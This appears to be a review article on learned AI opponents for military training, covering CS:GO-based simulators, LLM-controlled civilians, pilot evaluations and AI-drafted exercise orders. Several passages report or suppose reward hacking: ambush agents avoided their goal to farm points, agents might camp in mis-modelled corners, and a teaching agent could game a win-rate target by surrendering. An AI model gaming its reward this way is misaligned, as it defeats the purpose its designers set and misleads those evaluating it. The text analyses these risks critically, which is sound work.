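Ustun's team tested whether a waypoint grid might rule out the routes people actually take, using detailed recordings of professional tournaments in *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, a shooting game in which two teams of five fight over bomb sites. The researchers took 51,780 individual paths from 5,178 rounds on one map, Dust II. They rebuilt the map in Unity, covered it with waypoints, and matched each recorded position, taken every half second, to the nearest waypoint. When a player had passed several waypoints between two recorded positions, they used a shortest-path algorithm to fill the gap.

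Waypoint paths differed in length from the original paths by an average of 6.8 per cent. The match was better over whole rounds (R² = 0.96) than over half-second steps (R² = 0.76), where an R² of 1 would be a perfect fit.

In their abstract, Ustun and colleagues write that waypoint navigation produces paths similar to those of expert players. The test supports only the narrower claim that the grid can represent the routes experts chose, because the software built each waypoint path from a human recording and no learned agent had to choose a route. The learned teams fought at Razish, while the human paths came from Dust II. To find out whether agents move like people, the researchers would have to train agents on Dust II and compare their routes with the recorded ones.

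### A faster Counter-Strike

The lab has since built a simulator, DECOY, that could support such a test. *A Data-Driven Discretized CS:GO Simulation Environment* (Wang, Ustun and McGroarty, 2025) describes it. Its agents decide only where to go. They don't aim or fire, and the simulator plants or defuses the bomb automatically when the right player gets there. Agents move between waypoints 0.7 metres apart, and the software checks every link between waypoints by walking a simulated agent along it.

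Two models trained on tournament recordings replace the shooting. At each step, the first predicts, for each of the 50 pairings of an attacker with a possible victim, whether the attacker does any damage. It was right 90.8 per cent of the time on recordings kept back for testing. If it predicts damage, the second model generates the amount and the part of the body hit. Wang's team first tried a model that predicted the amount directly, but its predictions drifted towards the average. An average result rarely occurs, because a shot to the head may kill while a shot to the body only wounds. The final model draws from the range of results seen in real games.

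With graphics turned off and ten agents, DECOY ran about 16 times faster than real time. At that rate, the room-clearing team's nearly six weeks of fights would take less than three days. With 100 agents, the simulator ran only 1.7 times faster than real time.

Wang and colleagues tested the simulator's realism by feeding recorded human movements into it and using the models to determine who got hurt. The side that won the original game also won in the simulator 91.0 per cent of the time. The time at which a player died was off by 12.8 seconds on average, in rounds that last at most 155 seconds. A player who survives 12 seconds too long can change the rest of a firefight, and the researchers note that the right team sometimes won for the wrong reasons. Players tended to die too early, which the researchers attribute to damage models that treat each moment and each pair of players separately.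 The simulator also omits grenades and smoke, and it treats each round as independent, so players have no reason to hide and save a weapon for the next round.

The paper describes replays of human games and reports no trained opponents. Training opponents could expose further problems, because the damage models learned from places where professionals stood. An agent exploring the map might find an odd corner where the models wrongly predict that nobody can hit it, and stay there. The lab had already seen similar reward exploits in its ambush experiments.

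### Language models as civilians and observers

Some of the lab's recent work uses language models, which already contain a great deal of information about how people behave. In *Implicit Behavioral Alignment of Language Agents in High-Stakes Crowd Simulations* (Wang, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), language models controlled 80 civilians in a simulated school attack, while the attacker followed a script. The researchers wanted the crowd's behaviour to match estimates from crisis-response experts, who expected 28 per cent of people to run with the crowd, 26 per cent to hide where they were, 12 per cent to freeze, 10 per cent to fight back, and the rest to run alone or to run and then hide. Without adjustment, the simulated civilians almost always ran or hid.

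After each simulation, the researchers' method picks civilian characters whose behaviour was too common and edits their personality descriptions to make a rarer behaviour more likely, without ordering them to do it. One maths teacher, first described as analytical and patient, hid. Edits that made him anxious failed to make him freeze, because his classroom had plenty of hiding places. He fought back only after later edits made him commanding and heroic.

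The method reduced the gap between the crowd and the experts' estimates by 84 per cent, averaged over four measures and four language models. The most intuitive measure, the share of civilians who would have to act differently for the crowd to match the estimates, fell from about 47 to 16 per cent. The edited personalities also worked fairly well in an office building, where that share was about 25 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for unedited personalities.

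Wang and colleagues also report that editing personalities gave an average improvement of 34 per cent over telling each civilian what to do. But for two of the four language models, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3, direct instructions came closer to the experts' estimates on all four measures. The stronger argument for editing personalities is that it gives the civilians reasons for what they do. A civilian who is only told to hide might do so next to an open exit while everyone else escapes. Both methods are judged against expert estimates, so a good match doesn't prove that a real crowd would behave like this.

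At a workshop, the team showed experts similar scenarios with reinforcement learning agents, rule-based agents and language model agents. The experts thought the reinforcement learning agents often acted appropriately but were too rigid, and some ran straight towards the attacker. They criticised the rule-based agents for reacting in unison and found the language model agents the most varied and human-like, although these froze too often. The remarks show that agents can choose sensible actions and still look unrealistic to experts, but they are a weak basis for ranking the methods because the three demonstrations used different simulators and the team has not published a formal analysis.

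A language model that controlled an opponent would also have to follow what the other players were doing. *GameplayQA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,365 multiple-choice questions about videos from nine multiplayer games. Some ask what a player did or how often, while others require comparing recordings of the same match from several players' perspectives. People answered 80.5 per cent correctly, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 71.3 per cent. The 16 models averaged only 36.5 per cent on counting repeated events and 38.8 per cent on putting events from different videos in order. Fast shooting games were the hardest, and the models did worse on questions about other players' actions than on those about objects in the scene.

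The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well have closed the gap. Several models already outscored the people, who got 57.1 per cent, on questions about a player's intentions, but Wang and colleagues warn that such questions can have more than one defensible answer. The benchmark excludes questions about what a player should do next, because they would require estimating the value of different actions from video alone.

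## Whether adaptive opponents make better training

The lab's experiments measure how well learned agents fight, but a squad of them can win every simulated match and still train soldiers poorly. The case for using the agents in training depends on whether they would save money and whether soldiers would learn more from them.

### Fewer role-players and less scripting

Ustun and colleagues want simulations to depend less on people other than the trainees. If software can play the enemy, a platoon can practise wherever it is stationed and as often as it likes. Van Oijen and Toubman of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre make the same economic argument in *Are We Machine Learning Yet?* (2021). They also expect savings from reusing trained behaviours, which could be kept in a library and cover whole missions or single skills, such as choosing a target or evading a missile.

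People would still have to do some of the work, however. In *Requirements for Future SAFs*, Wray, Priest and colleagues (2015), from a software company and the US Navy's training research centre, point out that staff often step in because an exercise has drifted from what it was meant to teach. A simulated enemy with better tactics wouldn't prevent that drift, and might cause more of it.

Learned opponents also create extra work. Van Oijen and Toubman found no mention of machine learning on the websites of nine simulation packages, including OneSAF, so each project had to build its own connection to the learning software. They hoped that military operators would be training simulated forces themselves within five to ten years, between 2026 and 2031. Industry has moved in that direction. *From scripted to adaptive* (2026), ITEC's announcement of an April conference talk, promises self-learning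 enemies for existing military simulators. But Ustun and colleagues don't compare the cost of training and maintaining a policy with the cost of writing a script, so the saving is still a forecast.

### Opponents that trainees cannot memorise

People who repeat a scripted exercise can learn the script. Garinet and Murphy (2026) argue in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education* that officers who know an exercise well may learn how to succeed in it rather than how to deal with an intelligent enemy. Fighter pilots have a similar problem in simulated air combat, where virtual opponents lack variety. In the doctoral thesis *Calculated Moves*, Toubman (2020) attributes this to a shortage of behaviour models.

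Trainees could presumably learn the habits of a learned opponent with a fixed policy, just as they could those of a scripted one. An instructor could rotate several policies, but could also rotate several scripts or vary the enemy's starting positions. The fair comparison is therefore between a set of learned opponents and an equally varied set of scripts.

Van Oijen and Toubman describe a more ambitious possibility, simulated forces that adapt during the exercise to a trainee's performance or mental workload. Such forces would be much harder to memorise, but also less consistent. In Nextgov/FCW's *Adding generative AI to wargame training can improve realism* (2024), an interview about the military simulator VBS4, a company representative named Morrison says that customers for tactical simulations "expect predictable, repeatable results". Suppose one squad loses four soldiers in an exercise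 and another loses two. If both faced the same script, the second squad probably did better, but if the enemy had adapted in between, the instructor couldn't tell which squad did better.

Trainees could practise against varied opponents and be assessed against a fixed one. Garinet and Murphy similarly want adaptive opponents to supplement standardised training, which they regard as indispensable for doctrine and basic skills.

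### An opponent that wins may not teach

Wray and colleagues illustrate the difference between good tactics and good teaching with an exercise in which a pilot has to intercept two groups of enemy aircraft. The groups start far enough apart for the pilot to finish with the first before turning to the second. But if the pilot makes a defensive manoeuvre and falls behind schedule, the second group keeps coming, the two fights merge, and the pilot no longer gets to practise two separate intercepts.

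A human operator can rescue the exercise by temporarily turning the second group away. This is a poor tactical choice for the enemy, but it gives the pilot the intended practice. An agent trained to win would presumably press its advantage. Wray and colleagues therefore distinguish an opponent's behavioural realism from its "training fidelity", how well it gives each trainee experiences that suit the exercise's goal and the trainee's ability. They consider realism necessary but not sufficient. They also warn instructors against relying on traditional rules of thumb, such as always punishing a mistake, though they accept that defeat can sometimes motivate a trainee.

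An alternative is to reward the agent for teaching instead of winning. Van Oijen and Toubman think that simulated forces could adapt to maximise training value, "given the right measures", but those measures are hard to find. Suppose a designer decides that trainees learn best when they win 60 per cent of their fights, and rewards the agent for keeping them near that figure. The agent could surrender in six fights out of ten and beat the trainee easily in the other four, earning full reward while teaching very little. The lab's ambush agents did something similar when they stayed away from their goal to collect more points.

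Rewarding the agent when trainees actually improve would avoid this loophole, but the agent would need far more fights than trainees could supply, with a skills test after each one. Designers would probably have to train the agent against simulated trainees, then show that real trainees learn the same way. The lab's idea of preparing opponents at several levels of difficulty is more practical, but an opponent can be difficult for reasons unrelated to the lesson, such as unusually accurate shooting.

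### Simulator quirks and enemy doctrine

An agent learns what works in its simulator, including anything that works only because the simulator is wrong. Van Oijen and Toubman warn that a policy can fit its training simulator too closely and behave unexpectedly in another one that models sensors or weapons differently. Even in the original simulator, if the policy exploits a flaw, such as a solid wall that bullets pass through, soldiers will practise against a threat that doesn't exist. Wray and colleagues call the general danger negative training transfer, meaning that practice in the simulator makes people worse at the real task.

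Toubman encountered a milder version of this problem. In early trials, a red aircraft with learned behaviour kept switching between attack and defence when it was attacking one opponent while another attacked it, because tiny changes in the other aircraft's movements triggered a different rule each time. The switching may have worked well in automated fights, but Toubman considered it too unlike a human pilot's behaviour to use in a simulator with people, and changed the learning method to prevent it.

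Van Oijen and Toubman suggest varying the simulator's physics during training, so that the agent can't rely on one exact version, and retraining it in the simulator where it will be used. Varying the physics would help with quirks that differ between versions, but not with an error they all share. Retraining could teach the agent the flaws of the final simulator, so somebody still has to watch what it does.

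A tactic can also be physically possible but wrong for the exercise because the simulated enemy wouldn't use it. Van Oijen and Toubman advise against relying on machine learning alone where an instructor needs precise control or where forces must follow procedures strictly. Designers can impose rules on the agent, but each added rule leaves it less room to discover tactics.

How much this matters depends on the trainees. Wray and colleagues separate behaviour that follows doctrine from behaviour that departs from it but is still realistic and effective. A junior officer learning to recognise a standard enemy formation needs to see that formation, while an experienced commander may benefit more from an enemy that breaks the pattern. An agent trained only to win cannot identify which kind of trainee it is facing.

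Van Oijen and Toubman propose a hybrid approach, which they used to build an opponent for air combat. A neural network learned to fly in formation. Dynamic scripting, a form of reinforcement learning that selects and recombines human-written rules, controlled how the opponent engaged the enemy. A hand-written state machine selected which of these behaviours to use. The design keeps the opponent closer to known tactics, but it can engage the enemy only in ways that its stock of rules allows. Ustun's group had a related aim when it planned to supply doctrine through Sigma.

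### Whether instructors can understand and adjust it

Developers as well as critics have required simulated opponents to be understandable. BAE Systems' *Could we create an AI-driven tactics engine* sets out four criteria for a simulated dogfighting opponent. Trainees and instructors had to find its behaviour credible, and the developers had to be able to explain the results so that they could check them against specific training objectives. The opponent also had to be quick to train and able to handle any pursuit and evasion scenario.

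In NTSA's *Marine Wargames Blending AI with Human Thinking* (2023), a speaker named Mainz objects to a "black box AI" that tells commanders how to win. Mainz doubts that the military would trust lives to such a system and says it "doesn't help us become better thinkers". The objection is to software that gives advice, but it is also relevant to simulated opponents. A trainee who loses needs to know whether the enemy found a real weakness or got lucky, and the instructor can't explain the defeat without understanding what the enemy did.

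An instructor who doesn't know what a human role-player is thinking can ask. The instructor can also tell the role-player to leave the left flank open for the next ten minutes, but an ordinary policy has no input for such an order. The lab's research on adjustable priorities could eventually provide one, although its graph-based policies often followed the user's settings poorly.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning Through Feudal Multi-agent Hierarchy* (2022), a thesis on large wargames, examines how an intelligent opposing force could make a wargame fail. It proposes subjecting such agents to the Defense Department's verification, validation and accreditation process. Generally, verification checks that software does what its designers specified, validation checks that it represents the world well enough for its purpose, and accreditation is official approval for that use. The purpose matters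 because an opponent suitable for testing a plan may be unsuitable for teaching recruits. The thesis also compares a hierarchy of learning agents with a standard agent in increasingly complicated wargames. The hierarchy didn't perform well enough for large ones.

### Finding plans that people missed

Ustun and colleagues also expect learned red teams to help identify an enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action. Van Oijen and Toubman see a similar use in searching for weaknesses in weapons, tactics and plans. Many of the objections about teaching matter less here, because the product is a plan that experts can inspect before anyone trains against it.

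The argument is much stronger for dangerous enemy plans than for likely ones. If an agent finds a route that repeatedly gets its soldiers behind the blue force, and experts agree that real soldiers could take it, the planners have learned something useful even if the agent found it by accident. How likely a plan is depends on what the enemy wants and believes. The designers assume what the enemy wants when they write the reward function, and an agent that often chooses a plan in training provides no evidence that a real commander would choose it. A failed search also does not prove that a blue plan is safe, because the agent may not have trained for long enough. These limits are inferences from the method and would apply to any group that used it.

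### Pilots against learned opponents

Toubman's thesis contains an unusually careful test of learned opponents with military personnel. It compared four behaviour models written by professionals with four produced by dynamic scripting, each controlling a group of four red aircraft. The learned groups fought 40 simulated encounters against one blue formation and 40 against another, with a reward of 1 for defeating Blue and 0 otherwise. Eighty encounters are very few by the standards of ICT's experiments, but they were enough because the algorithm started from the professionals' own rules and altered versions of them, such as one with a turn in the opposite direction.

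Sixteen Dutch F-16 pilots, in teams of four, then flew against the models without knowing which ones a computer had generated. A former pilot replaced one of the pilots partway through. Five weapons instructors watched recordings and rated the red aircraft on a five-point scale. A trial run with two instructors had shown that 33 recordings were too many to rate in three hours, so each of the five rated ten from a pool of 16.

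Toubman planned to test for equivalence, which is more demanding than failing to find a difference. If *d* is the true difference between the average ratings and δ is the largest difference that would be unimportant, the data have to rule out both

d ≤ −δ and d ≥ δ.

If δ is half a point, for example, averages of 3.6 and 3.5 would count as equivalent only if the data ruled out a true difference of half a point or more in either direction. Five raters may be too few to rule that out.

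Toubman told Militaire Spectator that the instructors' assessment confirmed the generated models were "at least as good as the handwritten ones". The abstract of *Calculated Moves* is more cautious about ensuring that newly generated models are valid. The instructors' assessment is encouraging for learning methods that recombine human rules, but it is weaker evidence for ICT's neural network policies, which don't start from rules that professionals have already judged suitable.

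The experiment also measured the quality of the opponents, not how much the pilots learned. The two instructors in the trial run said they couldn't judge how well the red aircraft tested the pilots without knowing the pilots' experience level, so Toubman gave the later raters that information. This supports Wray and colleagues' view that an opponent's training value depends on who faces it.

No known study measures what trainees learn from ICT's agents. Such a study could train one group of soldiers against learned opponents and another against scripted ones for the same number of hours, then test both groups against human opponents neither had faced. In 2021, Van Oijen and Toubman wrote that the effectiveness of adaptive agents in training was still under investigation. The 2026 ITEC announcement advertises software that can link what happens in a fight to training effectiveness, but it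 includes no measurements.

### Mindgame and officer education

The US Marine Corps is now setting service members against an AI opponent on a larger scale, in an online tournament called Mindgame. In *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, Harper (2026) reported in October that it would run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, with wargames involving drone swarms and carrier strike groups. Military personnel, government civilians and defence contractors could apply to play. No results have appeared yet.

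The opponent comes from the company Strategy Robot, not from ICT. According to the Marine Corps announcement, it uses game theory to generate and evaluate courses of action, anticipate its opponent and adjust its strategy during the game. This could make it adaptive even if it learns nothing from the players. A chess program, for instance, calculates ahead to answer each move, but may be unchanged when the next game starts.

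Win rates would measure how strong the opponent is, but not whether it improves players' decisions. A language model will also review players' games with them and point out strengths and weaknesses. If players improve over the four months, the cause could be the opponent, the reviews or more practice.

Marine Corps University also runs an online tournament between human players, which could serve as a comparison. *Road to the Commandant's Cup* describes how each pair plays two games at once, swapping sides between them so neither player benefits from having the stronger force. The two tournaments use different wargames and attract volunteers, so comparing their players' progress would provide only suggestive evidence. Swapping sides would still be a good way to measure the AI's strength fairly.

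In November 2026, Garinet and Murphy proposed making AI opponents part of officer education. They want AI to help with red teaming, in which people take the enemy's side to challenge a plan and its assumptions. Good red teaming needs experienced staff and long preparation, so schools must choose between realism and the number of officers they can train. AI could offer more officers a wider range of enemies, while instructors keep control of the teaching.

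They attach conditions, including a clear doctrinal framework, training for instructors and continuing evaluation. Evaluation is especially important because one benefit they predict is more confident decision-making, and officers could gain confidence by repeatedly beating a weak opponent without making better decisions.

### Drafting the scenario instead of playing the enemy

ICT and the Army University have also used language models to help write the documents for large exercises, as *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* describes (Hans, Ustun and colleagues, 2025). Army University's writers start from what students need to learn, then choose the forces, find suitable terrain, such as a river for a river-crossing exercise, and invent the events leading up to the conflict. They then write the orders that students receive.

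Hans and colleagues divide this work into blocks and give each a colour according to how much human involvement it needs:

| Colour | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| Green | The language model produces the text automatically, provided its inputs are correct |
| Orange | The language model produces a draft, and a person checks or corrects it |
| Purple | A person makes the creative or subjective decisions, with suggestions from the language model |

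This division of work avoids some of the objections to learned opponents, because people still choose the lesson and can read a draft before students see it. However, the system produces orders and predicted unit positions rather than an enemy that fights, so an exercise built with it would still need people, scripts or learned agents to play the other side.

The researchers demonstrated one orange task and one green task with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. A coordinating language model sent queries to several helpers, each responsible for one kind of information, such as the units' purposes or the map. For the orange task, the coordinating model worked out where a unit was going, chose a route and estimated how far along it the unit would be on a given day. The map helper drew simplified pictures showing only the relevant units, obstacles and routes, because written descriptions of the terrain had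 led to confused directions and full maps contained too much distracting detail.

For the green task, the system wrote the part of an operations order that describes how units will move and fight. The researchers print its text beside an expert's version and conclude that the example shows the method is feasible and accurate. They give no scores, and the two texts differ in important ways. In this exercise, students act as the staff of the 25th Infantry Division. The expert's order tells the division to attack, cross a river (a "wet gap crossing") and seize two objectives on the far side. The generated order moves the division forward and mentions the same objectives, but leaves out the crossing.

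The omission may have come from the system's inputs rather than its writing, and a newer model might not repeat it. But the researchers had classed this as a task that needs no human check. Students who received the generated order might never plan the river crossing.
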